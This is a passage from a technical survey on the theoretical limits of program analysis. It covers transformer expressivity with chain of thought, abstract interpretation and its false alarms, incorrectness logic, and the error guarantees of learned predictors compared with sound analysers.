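| The same, with about logᵈ n repetitions of a block | Exactly TCᵈ | Softmax or averaging hard |
| Chain of about log n tokens | Only problems in TC⁰ | Softmax |
| Chain of about n tokens | Everything in linear time, nothing beyond roughly quadratic time | Averaging hard |
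| Chain of polynomial length | Exactly P | Averaging hard |
| Chain of unlimited length | Anything a Turing machine can compute | Softmax |

All the rows assume that precision grows with the logarithm of the text's length, including the chain. A short chain of about log n tokens adds little, since the transformer is still inside TC⁰. The result for chains of polynomial length comes from an earlier paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

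The result in the last row comes from *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025). For arbitrary inputs, their construction needs relative positional encoding, which tells the network how far apart two tokens are. Without growing precision or positional information, even an endless chain of reasoning adds little. In *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026) studied transformers of the original 2017 design with fixed-precision numbers and no positional encodings. If such a transformer never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a loop in which no token occurs twice.

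An unlimited chain of thought doesn't make the halting problem decidable, since simulating a program can only confirm that it halts. In practice, a model's input and chain of thought must also fit into a fixed-size context window.

### Longer chains and more chains

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that a somewhat longer chain always allows transformers to solve more problems. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, transformers with chains of about r(n)¹⁺ᵋ tokens can solve problems that no transformer can solve with about r(n) tokens. This theorem does not depend on any unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that a forward pass cannot run long programs.

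The proof uses two simulations. A transformer can simulate any algorithm that takes r(n) steps with a chain of about r(n) tokens, and an algorithm can simulate a transformer with such a chain in less than r(n)³ time. If transformers could solve no more problems with r(n)⁹ tokens than with r(n), then algorithms could solve no more problems in r(n)⁹ time than in r(n)³. This contradicts the Time Hierarchy Theorem (1965), which states that algorithms can solve more problems if they have sufficiently more time.

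Le and colleagues lower the exponent from 9 to 1 + ε by padding the inputs with filler symbols. They show that if raising the exponent from 1 to 1 + ε gained nothing, then raising it to 1 + 2ε would gain nothing, nor would raising it to 1 + 4ε, and so on. With ε = 0.01, ten doublings take the exponent past 9, which contradicts the ninth-power result. It is still open whether a longer chain helps if the increase is only a logarithmic factor, or if the chain is shorter than the input.

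The same simulations limit how well a transformer can determine whether a program stops within n³ steps, where n is the combined length of the program and its input. By the Time Hierarchy Theorem, no algorithm can always answer this question in much less than n³ time. An algorithm can simulate a transformer that writes a chain of about n tokens in about n² time, so no transformer can answer correctly for every program with a chain that short, whatever its weights.

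Many short chains are not a substitute for a long one. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, studied graphs with two separate parts, where the task is to find out which of two vertices is connected to a starting vertex. One chain of polynomial length can solve this by searching the graph. A majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length does hardly better than guessing, because the chains and the vote together still form a TC⁰ circuit. (This half of the theorem assumes that TC⁰ does not contain every problem solvable with about log n bits of memory.)

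They also analysed a simplified model in which each step of the chain looks up the neighbours of one vertex. If the graph consists of two paths of length L, then L − 1 lookups always find the answer, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the chance of being right is exactly 1/2. In their experiments, small transformers trained for a similar task and an open 32-billion-parameter reasoning model sometimes needed many more chains when each chain was slightly shorter. Following jumps through a program is the same kind of task, so tracing a program once in full may be more useful than judging it a hundred times with short chains.

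### Type checking with few parameters

Some questions about programs need very little computation if the code is tidy. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers are Efficient Compilers, Provably*, designed a small C-like language, Mini-Husky, and asked how large a transformer must be to do three parts of a compiler's work. The first is to build the syntax tree, which shows how expressions and blocks nest. The second, symbol resolution, links each name to its definition, and the third finds type errors. Take this fragment:

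```
let a = 1;
{ let a = 2.5; }
f(a)
```

The `a` in the last line refers to the first definition, since the second is valid only inside the braces. If `f` takes a fractional number, the call is a type error, because Mini-Husky never converts types automatically.

Let L be the number of tokens in the code, D a limit on the depth of the syntax tree, and H the number of rounds that type inference takes to work out the types the programmer left out. Zhai and colleagues proved that a transformer can handle syntax trees and symbol resolution with a number of layers and a width (the length of each token's list) that both grow like log L + D. For type errors, the bound is log L + D + H. They describe the number of parameters as logarithmic in L, but each layer contains tables whose size is the square of the width, so the total grows more like the cube of these sums, which is still far smaller than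 L for long programs.

The transformer in the proof builds the tree from the bottom up. In each round it assembles, in parallel, all the nodes whose parts are ready, so D rounds are enough. It then works down the tree and labels every definition and every use of a name with the blocks that enclose it, after which a single attention layer can match uses to definitions. Writing all the weights by hand would be impractical, so Zhai and colleagues created Cybertron, a programming language in which every correctly typed program corresponds to a transformer.

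The number of layers grows with log L, so the theorem does not show that a transformer of fixed depth can do these tasks at every length. The theorem also depends on D and H being small. Zhai and colleagues justify this by the advice that programmers should avoid deep nesting and long functions, but machine-generated code need not follow that advice. None of the three tasks is about a semantic property, since two programs can behave identically even if only one has a type error.

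The result is much worse for recurrent networks, which keep only a state of fixed size as they read. Even if D and H are constant, the size they need for that state grows in proportion to L. Suppose a program declares k functions, each with one argument that is an integer, a fraction or a truth value, and then calls one of them. After reading the declarations, the network must be in a different state for each of the 3ᵏ possible sets, because a later call could reveal any difference between them. This takes about 1.6 bits per function. A transformer doesn't have to compress the declarations, because it can look back at them. This comparison slightly overstates the transformer's advantage, though, because a transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token, so its working memory also grows with L.

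Zhai and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on artificial programs with random function names, in which some calls had arguments of the wrong type. As the networks grew, transformers became better than recurrent networks at working out the expected types. The main comparison uses accuracy on the training programs, which reasonably measures what a network can represent but not how it handles new code.

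### From brackets to unbounded loops

The following table lists questions about programs, roughly from easiest to hardest. Each question from the third row to the second-last is complete for its class, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. NC¹ contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve in depth about log n. NL contains those that an algorithm can solve with about log n bits of memory if it always guesses the right path. NP contains the problems for which every yes answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems solvable with polynomial memory, and EXP contains those solvable in exponential time.

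In the rows for NP, P and PSPACE, variables hold a fixed number of bits. With unlimited integers, even straight-line code (code without branches or loops) can be too slow to run, because the line `x = x * x` doubles the number of digits each time it occurs.

| Question | Difficulty | What is enough | What is too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the brackets match, with nesting of at most D? | In TC⁰ | One pass | – |
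| Are there type errors, with D and H bounded? | At most TC¹ | One pass, with layers growing like log L | Nothing known |
| What is the value of a formula of any nesting, such as `(True and False) or True`? | NC¹ | Padding and about log n repetitions | One pass, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ (unproved) |
| Can jumps lead to this line, ignoring conditions? | NL | Padding and about log n repetitions | One pass, if TC⁰ ≠ NL (unproved) |
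| What does straight-line code return on a given input? | P | Chain of polynomial length | One pass, if TC⁰ ≠ P (unproved) |
| Does some input break an assertion in loop-free code? | NP | Exponentially long chain | Polynomial chain, if P ≠ NP (unproved) |
| Does a program with loops but finite memory reach a bad state? | PSPACE | Exponentially long chain | One pass (proved); polynomial chain, if P ≠ PSPACE (unproved) |
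| Does a program stop within t steps, with t written in digits? | EXP | Exponentially long chain | Polynomial chain (proved) |
| Does a program with unlimited memory ever reach a bad state? | Undecidable | Nothing; an unlimited chain can confirm only yes | Any transformer (proved) |

Most of the exclusions are unproved because complexity theorists have separated few of these classes. Leaving aside TC¹, which lies between NL and P, each class from TC⁰ to EXP contains the ones above it in the table. The Time Hierarchy Theorem shows that P is smaller than EXP, and a similar theorem for memory shows that NL is smaller than PSPACE. Since TC⁰ lies inside NL, one forward pass provably cannot decide safety for every program with finite memory. For the rows in between, a proof that one pass is enough would surprise nearly every complexity theorist, but no one has ruled it out yet.

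Checking a suggested answer is often easier than finding one. Given an input that is supposed to break an assertion in loop-free code, a model can test it by running the code step by step in a chain of thought of polynomial length. Without a suggested input, the obvious method is to try them all, and n yes-or-no inputs have 2ⁿ combinations. Loops can make even a single input hard to check, because a program with only 50 bits of memory can pass through about 10¹⁵ states.

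### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until recently, computer scientists had a more precise estimate of how hard it is to check assertions in loop-free code. It was based on 3-SAT, the problem of finding values that make a formula like `(x or y or not z) and (not x or z or w)` true. Programmers can turn any such formula into an assertion that fails exactly when the formula is true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. A model that writes a chain of r tokens does about r² steps of computation, so it would have needed chains of roughly 2^(cn/2) tokens to settle every assertion of this kind.

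In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with a new algorithm for 3-SAT. Lance Fortnow explains in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the main factor in the algorithm's running time is 2^O(n log log n / √log n). The exponent grows more slowly than cn for every c > 0. A stronger version of the hypothesis, about formulas with longer clauses, was refuted at the same time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation. An internal Claude model found its core algorithm without human input.

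Any lower bound for assertion checking that assumed either hypothesis has therefore lost its support. This doesn't make assertions easier to check in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries all the possibilities for any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory.

Whether P equals NP is still open, and the new running time is compatible with either answer because it is far above polynomial. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November 2026. This is the counterpart of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply numbers, and it does not settle the original question. If P did equal NP, a chain of reasoning of polynomial length would be enough to find an input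 that breaks an assertion in loop-free code, or to show that none exists.

### Expressible does not mean learned

Even when suitable weights exist, training may never find them. People constructed the weights in these proofs by translating a known algorithm into layers, whereas training relies only on examples, and many different sets of weights can fit the same examples.

Jiang and colleagues build their simulation of Turing machines from operations that correspond to transformers with length generalization, meaning a model trained on short inputs can also be right on longer ones. They also trained transformers on problems that involve non-linear arithmetic, and the results agreed with the theory. This makes it more plausible that a model could learn their construction, but it does not guarantee that a given training run will.

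What a model learns also depends on the kind of reasoning in its training examples. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained transformers to write out different kinds of graph search before answering. Some of these chains of reasoning contained a valid proof of the answer but were so short that models trained on them did barely better than guessing. In a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, the chains gradually became longer.

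The limits on what a transformer can express concern the worst case, so a model that answers in one pass could still be right about nearly all the functions programmers ask it to check. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating worst-case theorems to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge for the field.

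## How do sound analyses avoid wrong answers, and what do they give up?

A sound analysis never calls an incorrect program correct, because it considers every state the program can reach, and usually many more that it can't. If none of these states violates the specification, the program is correct. If any does, the analysis gives a warning, which is a false alarm if the program never reaches such a state.

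The standard theory of sound analyses is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. *A Personal Historical Perspective on Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot, 2024) traces it to a 1973 summer school, where Radhia Cousot saw Edsger Dijkstra prove programs correct by inventing invariants. Abstract interpretation lets a computer find invariants.

### From sets of states to intervals

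A state consists of the values of all the variables at one moment in a run. Each point in a program has a set of states in which some run reaches that point. No algorithm can compute these sets exactly for every program, because it could then decide safety. An abstract interpreter instead uses simpler descriptions of sets, from a fixed collection called an abstract domain. In the domain of intervals, a description gives a lower and an upper bound for each variable.

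Two functions connect the sets with their descriptions. Abstraction turns a set into the tightest description that covers it, so {0, 3, 10} becomes [0, 10]. Concretisation turns a description into the set of all values that fit it, so [0, 10] becomes the eleven integers from 0 to 10. Abstraction followed by concretisation can add values, eight in this case, but never removes any, so the result is called an over-approximation.

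The analyser has a rule for each kind of instruction. For example, if `x` lies in [a, b], then `x + 1` lies in [a + 1, b + 1]. Where two branches meet, the analyser takes the smallest interval that contains both results. A rule is sound if its result covers every state the instruction can produce from the states described by the rule's input. If all the rules are sound, so is the analysis of a whole program, because the descriptions before and after each step cover every state the program can be in at that point.

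### A loop that counts to 100

Loops need more work, because the analyser doesn't know in advance how often they run:

```
x = 0
while x < 100:
    x = x + 1
assert x == 100
```

The analyser looks for an interval that contains `x` every time execution reaches the loop's condition. On the first visit, this is [0, 0]. One round of the loop turns it into [1, 1], and the smallest interval that contains both is [0, 1]. The second round gives [0, 2], and after 100 rounds the interval is [0, 100]. In the next round, the condition `x < 100` cuts the interval to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and including the initial 0 gives [0, 100] again. The interval has stopped changing, so it is a fixed point, and "x is between 0 and 100" is an invariant. When the loop ends, `x` is also at least 100, so it must be exactly 100 and the assertion holds.

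If the loop counted to a billion, this method would need a billion rounds, and if the loop counted forever, the method would never finish. Analysers therefore use widening, which sets to infinity any bound that is still changing. Each bound can jump to infinity only once, so the analysis always stops.

| Step | `x` at the loop's condition | `x` after the loop |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | [0, 0] | Not reached |
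| After one round | [0, 1] | Not reached |
| Widening | [0, ∞) | [100, ∞) |
| One more round without widening | [0, 100] | [100, 100] |

After widening, the analyser can't rule out that `x` is 101 after the loop, so stopping there would cause a false alarm. The last step, called narrowing, recovers the lost bound. Narrowing is sound because if a round starts with an interval that covers every value `x` can actually take, the interval it produces does too.

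### Two ways to write zero

Widening is not the only cause of false alarms. Suppose that `x` is between 0 and 10:

```
y = x
z = x - y
assert z == 0
```

The analyser finds that `y` is also in [0, 10]. Subtracting one number in this interval from another can give anything from −10 to 10, so the analyser puts `z` in [−10, 10] and warns that the assertion may fail. Each step gives the best possible interval, but intervals cannot record that `x` and `y` are equal. If the programmer replaces the first two lines with `z = 0`, the analyser accepts the program, even though `z` has the same value as before.

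So whether a sound analyser accepts a program can depend on how the code is written, although correctness depends only on what the code does. *Elusive but Coverable* (Carpenter and Giacobazzi, 2026) cites an earlier result that every abstract domain that keeps some but not all information about the states, not only intervals, treats some programs differently even though they compute the same function. The earlier paper, *Abstract Extensionality* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2020), also connects this loss of precision with code obfuscation, the practice of rewriting a program to make it hard to understand.

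A richer domain can prove the assertion. Convex polyhedra, for example, describe states by linear inequalities between variables, which can express `x = y`, but computing with them is slower. Astrée, an analyser for C programs, uses a faster method, which David Monniaux describes in *Completeness in Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation, a Personal Point of View*. It records that `y` stands for `x`, rewrites `x - y` as `x - x`, and simplifies this to 0. It then keeps only the values that both the original and the rewritten calculation allow. These substitutions can also hide useful information, and Monniaux reports that this caused false alarms on some industrial programs.

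### When knowing more makes a proof fail

One would expect an analyser to prove more when it has more information. With widening, the opposite can happen. Monniaux gives the example of an index that moves around a circular array:

```
pos = 0
while True:
    if ready():
        if pos >= 42: pos = 0
        else: pos = pos + 1
    assert pos < 1000
```

The upper bound on `pos` moves from 0 to 1, and widening replaces it with infinity. Narrowing doesn't recover the true bound of 42, because `pos` keeps its old value whenever `ready()` returns False. Unless the analyser uses the assertion to limit `pos`, the interval stays at [0, ∞) and the analyser raises a false alarm. But if the programmer says only that `pos` starts between 0 and 42, the first round leaves the interval [0, 42] unchanged. The analyser then has its fixed point without widening, and the proof succeeds even though the analyser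 has less information about the starting value.

Adding a variable can also spoil a proof, even if it has no effect on the others:

```
i = 0; j = 0
while True:
    if coin(): i = 0
    else: i = 1; j = 0
    if i == 0: j = j + 1
```

Interval analysis can establish that `i` is always 0 or 1. The variable `j` only counts how many rounds in a row `i` has been 0. A polyhedral analysis represents the possible pairs (i, j) after n rounds as a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, n). The slanted side is the only upper bound on `i`, but it moves every round, so widening removes it. Polyhedra therefore give a worse result than intervals here, although they are the more expressive domain.

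Monniaux calls methods that use widening brittle, since a seemingly irrelevant change can determine whether they succeed. Newer methods that don't use widening can be brittle too. For example, one method in the widely used solver Z3 may find an invariant or run out of time depending on the names of the variables.

Some methods avoid this by calculating the best invariant instead of guessing it. In the array example, [0, h] is an invariant if one more round doesn't raise the upper bound, so h = max(h, min(42, h + 1)). The smallest solution is 42. For programs that do ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether any polyhedron with at most a given number of faces would prove a safety property, but the general method is slow.

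If the number of faces is unlimited, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists, even for programs with only linear arithmetic. Monniaux proved that none exists if programs can also test quadratic equations. His proof takes a simple machine and adds two variables that move one step along a parabola whenever the machine takes a step. If the machine stops, the variables visit finitely many points, and a polyhedron can contain them all without extending below the curve. If the machine runs forever, any polyhedron that contains all the points must extend below the curve. So a polyhedron can prove that the program never goes below the curve if and only if the machine stops, and deciding whether such a polyhedron exists would solve the halting problem.

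### A correct program that the analyser rejects

Better domains and methods can remove particular false alarms, but by Rice's theorem no sound analyser that always stops can avoid all of them. For any such analyser, there is a mechanical way to write a correct program that it rejects. Let `accepts(p)` be an analyser for safety, and let `fail()` lead to the bad state:

```
def s():
    if accepts(S): fail()
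```

Here S is the text of the whole program, which the program can obtain the same way a program that prints its own source code does. If the analyser accepted S, the program would fail, and the analyser would have accepted an unsafe program. A sound analyser never does this, so it rejects S. The program then returns without failing, so it was safe.

Adding S to a list of programs that the analyser always accepts would keep it sound, but the same construction would defeat the new analyser too. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, shows that there is also no best verifier. Any sound verifier that fails to confirm some true statement can be improved in the same way, by adding that one answer, so the best verifier would have to confirm every true statement. Rice's theorem rules this out for non-trivial semantic properties.

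The construction also works for methods that may run forever. Suppose an algorithm prints a list of programs, all of which are safe. We can write a program that generates this list and calls `fail()` if it finds its own text there. This program can't be on the list, because then it would fail, and every program on the list is safe. So the list omits this program, which is safe because it never finds its own text and never calls `fail()`.

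Logicians call a set productive if some algorithm can take any method that lists only members of the set and produce a member that the method leaves out. The set of safe programs is productive, which is a stronger claim than saying that no algorithm can list them all. Programmers are unlikely to write programs like `s` by accident, though. In practice, false alarms come from ordinary losses of precision like the one in `x - y`.

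### When an abstraction loses nothing

Some abstractions are complete, meaning that they lose nothing relevant to the question. For example, if a calculation only adds and multiplies whole numbers, keeping just the last digit at every step always gives the correct last digit of the result.

Monniaux and his colleagues found a less obvious example in processor caches, which keep recently used blocks of memory close to the processor. Many caches evict the block that has gone unused longest. An analyser can tell whether a block is still in such a cache from the set of other blocks used since it was last used, regardless of their order. The analysis is exact for a simplified version of the program in which every branch can go either way. Since there is only one right answer, its developers could check their implementation against a slower method, and doing so revealed a subtle bug.

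Such cases are rare. *Local Completeness in Abstract Interpretation* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues) notes that only very simple abstractions are complete for all programs and inputs. *Analyzing Program Analyses* (Giacobazzi, Logozzo and Ranzato) calls the set of programs for which a given abstraction is complete its completeness class. Some useful programs are in such classes. *Monotonicity and the Precision of Program Analysis* (Campion, Dalla Preda and colleagues, 2024) proves that certain abstractions at least as precise as intervals allow a complete analysis of monotone programs for suitable inputs. Roughly, a program is monotone if a larger input never gives a smaller output, so the ends of the input interval determine the ends of the output interval.

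Carpenter and Giacobazzi study a weaker requirement, called local completeness, which concerns one given set of inputs. Take this function, and suppose that its input is always 0 or 10:

```
def f(x):
    if x == 7: return 100
    while True: pass
```

On its real inputs, `f` never returns anything. The interval that covers them, [0, 10], also contains 7, for which `f` returns 100. Abstracting the inputs has therefore added an output that can't occur. In general, let I be the set of inputs, f(I) the set of outputs they lead to, and ρ(S) the result of abstracting a set S and then concretising it. The abstraction is locally complete for f on I if

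ρ(f(I)) = ρ(f(ρ(I))).

For the function above, the left side is empty and the right side is {100}.

No algorithm can list all the programs for which intervals are locally complete on these inputs, or all those for which they are not. The proof builds two functions from an arbitrary program `M`:

1. The first runs `M` and then behaves like `f`. If `M` stops, the abstraction is incomplete for this function. If `M` never stops, the function never returns, so the abstraction is complete.
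2. The second returns 100 if `x` is 7. For any other input it runs `M` and returns 100 if `M` stops. If `M` stops, the function returns 100 for every input, so the abstraction is complete. If `M` never stops, the function behaves like `f`, and the abstraction is incomplete.

If we had a list of all the complete cases, we could use the first function to confirm that `M` never stops. A list of all the incomplete cases would let us do the same with the second function. No program can produce either list. Carpenter and Giacobazzi prove that both sets are productive for every non-trivial abstract domain and every non-empty set of inputs that the domain can't describe exactly.

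Their more surprising result is that one can still list representatives of the complete programs. The following procedure turns any program e into a program e′ for which the abstraction is locally complete:

1. If the input is outside ρ(I), e′ runs e as usual.
2. Otherwise e′ runs e on the input but holds back the output.
3. It then runs e on all the inputs in I in parallel and abstracts the outputs found so far.
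4. Once this abstraction contains the output from step 2, e′ returns it. If that never happens, e′ runs forever.

Applied to `f`, the procedure gives a program that never returns, because `f` has no outputs for 0 and 10. If the abstraction was already complete for e, the wait always ends, so e and e′ compute the same function. Applying the procedure to every program therefore gives a list that contains at least one program for every function that the complete programs compute. (The theorem requires that membership in any abstracted set is decidable, and that a growing set's abstraction can be computed from its finite parts, both of which are true of intervals.)

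On every input in I, e′ returns the same output as e, and it blocks only outputs that come from the extra inputs the abstraction added. Carpenter and Giacobazzi hope such transformations could help repair code so that analysers handle it more precisely. For now the result is theoretical, since e′ has to run e on many other inputs before it answers, and no algorithm can tell in general whether e and e′ differ.

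Local completeness describes the best result a domain could give, which an analyser may not achieve. Both ways of writing zero compute the same function, so intervals are locally complete for both, yet the analyser fails on `x - y` because it analyses one instruction at a time. No algorithm can compute the best result for every program, because it could then decide whether a given value lies in the tightest interval around any program's outputs, which would contradict Rice's theorem.

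### Finding an assertion is harder than checking one

Cousot and colleagues proved the common belief that analysing a program is harder than verifying it. In their model, an analyser takes a program and has to find a true assertion about it, such as a range for its output, from a fixed set. A verifier takes a program and an assertion from the same set, and answers "true" or "don't know".

Any analyser can serve as a verifier by answering "true" if the assertion it returns implies the one in question. If the set of assertions is finite, a verifier can also serve as an analyser by trying every assertion and returning the strongest one it confirms. This works under mild conditions, one being that a verifier that can prove two assertions can also prove their conjunction.

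With infinitely many assertions, a verifier may have no equivalent analyser. Consider the assertions "stops on input 0 within n steps", for every n, together with one assertion that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for at most n steps. An equivalent analyser would have to return the assertion with the smallest correct n if the program stops, and the always-true assertion if it doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem.

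Cousot and colleagues state their theorem for every infinite set of assertions, but their proof covers only this example. The theorem has trivial exceptions, such as an infinite set of assertions that are all true of every program. The proof does show that no general method converts verifiers into equivalent analysers for all infinite sets. This is one reason it helps if a person or a language model suggests an invariant, since the tool then only has to check it.

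### Reporting only real bugs

Developers who see too many false alarms stop reading the warnings. Peter O'Hearn, who co-founded Facebook's analyser Infer, gives "Don't spam the developers!" as the first axiom of bug finding at scale. A tool that follows this axiom can reverse a sound analyser's trade-off by reporting only bugs that can really occur, even though it will miss some.

Hoare logic, the traditional way to reason about correctness, uses over-approximation. In it, {P} c {Q} means that every state the code c can reach from a state in P is in Q. In incorrectness logic, which O'Hearn published in 2020, [P] c [Q] means that c can reach every state in Q from some state in P.

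In the example with `x - y`, "z is between −10 and 10" is a valid conclusion in Hoare logic but not in incorrectness logic, because the code can't reach a state in which `z` is 5. "x and y are both 3 and z is 0" is valid in incorrectness logic, although it leaves out most of the possible states. If a valid conclusion in incorrectness logic includes an error, some run produces that error.

The two logics also allow different shortcuts. A proof in Hoare logic can leave out details, such as the fact that `x` equals `y`, but it has to cover every path through the code. Incorrectness logic lets a proof skip whole paths, as long as it is exact about the ones it keeps. A bug finder can therefore examine only the first three rounds of a loop, and any bug it finds there is real. It will miss a bug that first appears in the fiftieth round, so finding no bugs does not show that the program is correct.

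*Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic* (Le, Raad and colleagues, 2022) describes Pulse-X, an analyser that uses this approach and works on the parts of a program separately. The bugs it found in large programs included 15 new ones. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but it doesn't show how many bugs Pulse-X missed.

An analysis can also combine over- and under-approximation, as Baldan, Bruni and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Checking as Program Verification by Abstract Interpretation*. They look for a set of real counterexamples whose abstraction covers every counterexample. If the set is empty, the property holds. Otherwise, each member is a real violation. If the proof fails because the domain is too coarse, the point of failure indicates what to add to the domain.

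In one example, a car waits at a traffic light, and the property to prove is that whenever the light is green, the car is driving at the next step. The property is true, but the initial domain does not distinguish between some situations, so the analysis gives a false alarm. Adding a description of exactly the two states with a green light, and another of its overlap with an existing description, completes the proof. Like any sound method, this one will still fail on some programs, because no finite series of such repairs works for every program.

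### Soundness with exceptions

Real programming languages have features that make sound analysis very difficult. For instance, Python's `exec(s)` runs the text in `s` as code. If `s` comes from a user, the code could change almost any variable, so a sound analyser would have to warn about nearly everything that follows.

Astrée avoids such problems by restricting the language. Cousot (2007) describes it as a tool for proving that C programs have no run-time errors, as long as they don't use recursion or allocate memory while running. It handles arrays, pointers and pointer arithmetic, and by 2007 it had analysed programs of up to a million lines. The restrictions rule out a lot of ordinary software, but they suit control software, which often avoids recursion and run-time memory allocation anyway.

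Other tools accept the whole language but ignore the effects of some features. Such a tool might assume that `exec` never changes any of the program's variables. Researchers call an analysis "soundy" if it is sound except for a deliberate, documented list of such assumptions. The ignored features typically include code the program generates while running, functions it looks up by name, and libraries written in another language. A soundy tool's proof of correctness is reliable only if the program doesn't violate the listed assumptions. Users have to check this themselves, and large programs often use at least one of the features on the list.

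Even without such exceptions, soundness depends on an accurate model of the language. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) compares almost identical factorial functions in Haskell and OCaml. For an input of 30, the Haskell version correctly returns 265252859812191058636308480000000. The OCaml version returns 458793068007522304, because its integers have a fixed size and the result doesn't fit. An analyser that assumed unlimited integers could soundly accept the Haskell version but would be wrong to accept the OCaml one.

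The compiler can also introduce a bug into the machine code, even if the source code is correct. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source code prescribes. According to Bernardi and colleagues, it also allowed Airbus to improve the worst-case running time of some of its software by 12%.

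## How does a learned predictor differ from a sound analysis?

A sound analysis guarantees that every program it accepts has the property being checked. A learned predictor is a network trained on programs with known verdicts, and it offers only an error rate on programs like those in its test set. It can miss defects as well as raise false alarms, and its wrong answers look the same as its right ones.

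### The two guarantees

Let c(p) be 1 if the program p meets its specification and 0 if it doesn't. Let A(p) be the answer of a sound analysis and h(p) the answer of a predictor, where 1 means "correct". Soundness is the statement

for every program p: if A(p) = 1, then c(p) = 1.

The corresponding statement for the predictor is

Pr[h(p) ≠ c(p)] ≤ ε, for p drawn from a distribution D.

D gives each program a probability, such as the chance that it is the next function someone adds to a certain codebase. The first formula doesn't mention D, so it still holds when programs come from a new source or from an attacker looking for a bad program that the analysis accepts. However, the formula guarantees nothing when A(p) = 0. The second formula covers both kinds of mistake, but only on average over D. With ε = 0.1%, the predictor could be wrong about every program of some kind, as long as that kind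 makes up no more than 0.1% of D.

The difference matters more as the number of verdicts grows. If a sound analysis accepts all 1,000 functions of a program, all 1,000 meet their specifications. If a learned predictor has an independent 0.1% chance of error on each function, the chance that all 1,000 verdicts are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

### What a test set can show

Developers estimate ε with a held-out test set of programs not used in training. Suppose they draw n programs independently from D and the predictor gets all of them right. If its error rate is ε, the chance of this is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once ε is greater than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. With 3,000 programs and no errors, they can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate on D is below about 0.1%.

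Under the same conditions, one error in 3,000 programs raises the bound to about 0.16%. Showing an error rate below one in a million takes about 3 million programs without an error. The bound also holds only if the developers chose the predictor before they saw the test results. If they try 100 versions and keep one that makes no errors, the bound rises to about 0.25%, because any of the 100 could have made no errors by luck.

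The bound on missed defects can be far weaker than the bound on all errors. If only 30 of the 3,000 programs are incorrect and the predictor catches all 30, the same calculation with n = 30 gives an upper bound of 9.5% on the fraction of defects it misses.

A test on programs drawn from D may give no bound on the error rate under a different distribution. If no program is more than m times as likely under the new distribution as under D, the error rate is at most m times as high. With m = 50, a bound of 0.1% becomes 5%. The test gives no bound for programs that never occur in D.

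### Most machines fall off the tape

Undecidability alone does not keep a predictor's accuracy low. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. A machine starts on the leftmost cell, and if it tries to move further left, it falls off the tape and its run is over. Hamkins and Miasnikov count this as not halting, because the machine never reached its halt state. Their algorithm is simple:

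1. Run the machine until it halts, falls off the tape, or enters some state for the second time. With n states, this takes at most n steps.
2. If it halted, answer "halts". If it fell off, answer "doesn't halt". If it repeated a state, give no answer.

Hamkins and Miasnikov proved that the share of n-state Turing machines for which their method decides halting approaches 100% as n grows. When a machine enters a new state, half of the possible rules for that state move left and half move right, so until a state repeats, each move is like a coin toss. Half of all machines fall off the edge of the tape at the first step and another eighth at the third. By a 1921 theorem of George Pólya, such a random walk eventually reaches the edge with probability 1, and a machine with enough states almost certainly gets there before it repeats one. The convergence is slow, though. By the coin-toss estimate,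 roughly 8% of machines with 10,000 states repeat a state first.

Nearly all the answers are "doesn't halt", so a predictor that gave this answer for every machine would also be right about nearly 100% of large machines. It would be wrong about every machine that halts, including any that does something useful.

The theorem depends on the tape having a left end. If the tape is infinite in both directions, no machine can fall off it, and Hamkins and Miasnikov did not know whether halting is still decidable for almost all machines. The question was still open in 2015.

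Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, calls this sort of thing "an anomaly stealing the result", meaning that the proof works for a reason that has little to do with how hard it is to decide halting. His artificial example is a language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++, and otherwise it halts at once. Any C++ program can also be written in SpaciousC++, yet an algorithm that only checks for the spaces is right about almost every program.

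In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay compute, for any k, a time limit T such that a program still running at T has less than a 2⁻ᵏ chance of halting later. But this probability is over running times as well as programs, and they assume, without deriving it, a computable distribution for the running times. Every such distribution makes long times rare, so, as Valmari points out, the bound follows from the assumption.

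Calude and Stay call the assumption crucial and argue for it separately. An N-bit program is a short description of when it stops. If it runs for much more than 2²ᴺ steps, it can therefore stop only at a time with an unusually short description, and such times become rarer as the number of steps grows. This supports the assumption only weakly, because it limits when a program can stop without making it unlikely that the program stops at one of those times.

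### Languages in which hard programs stay common

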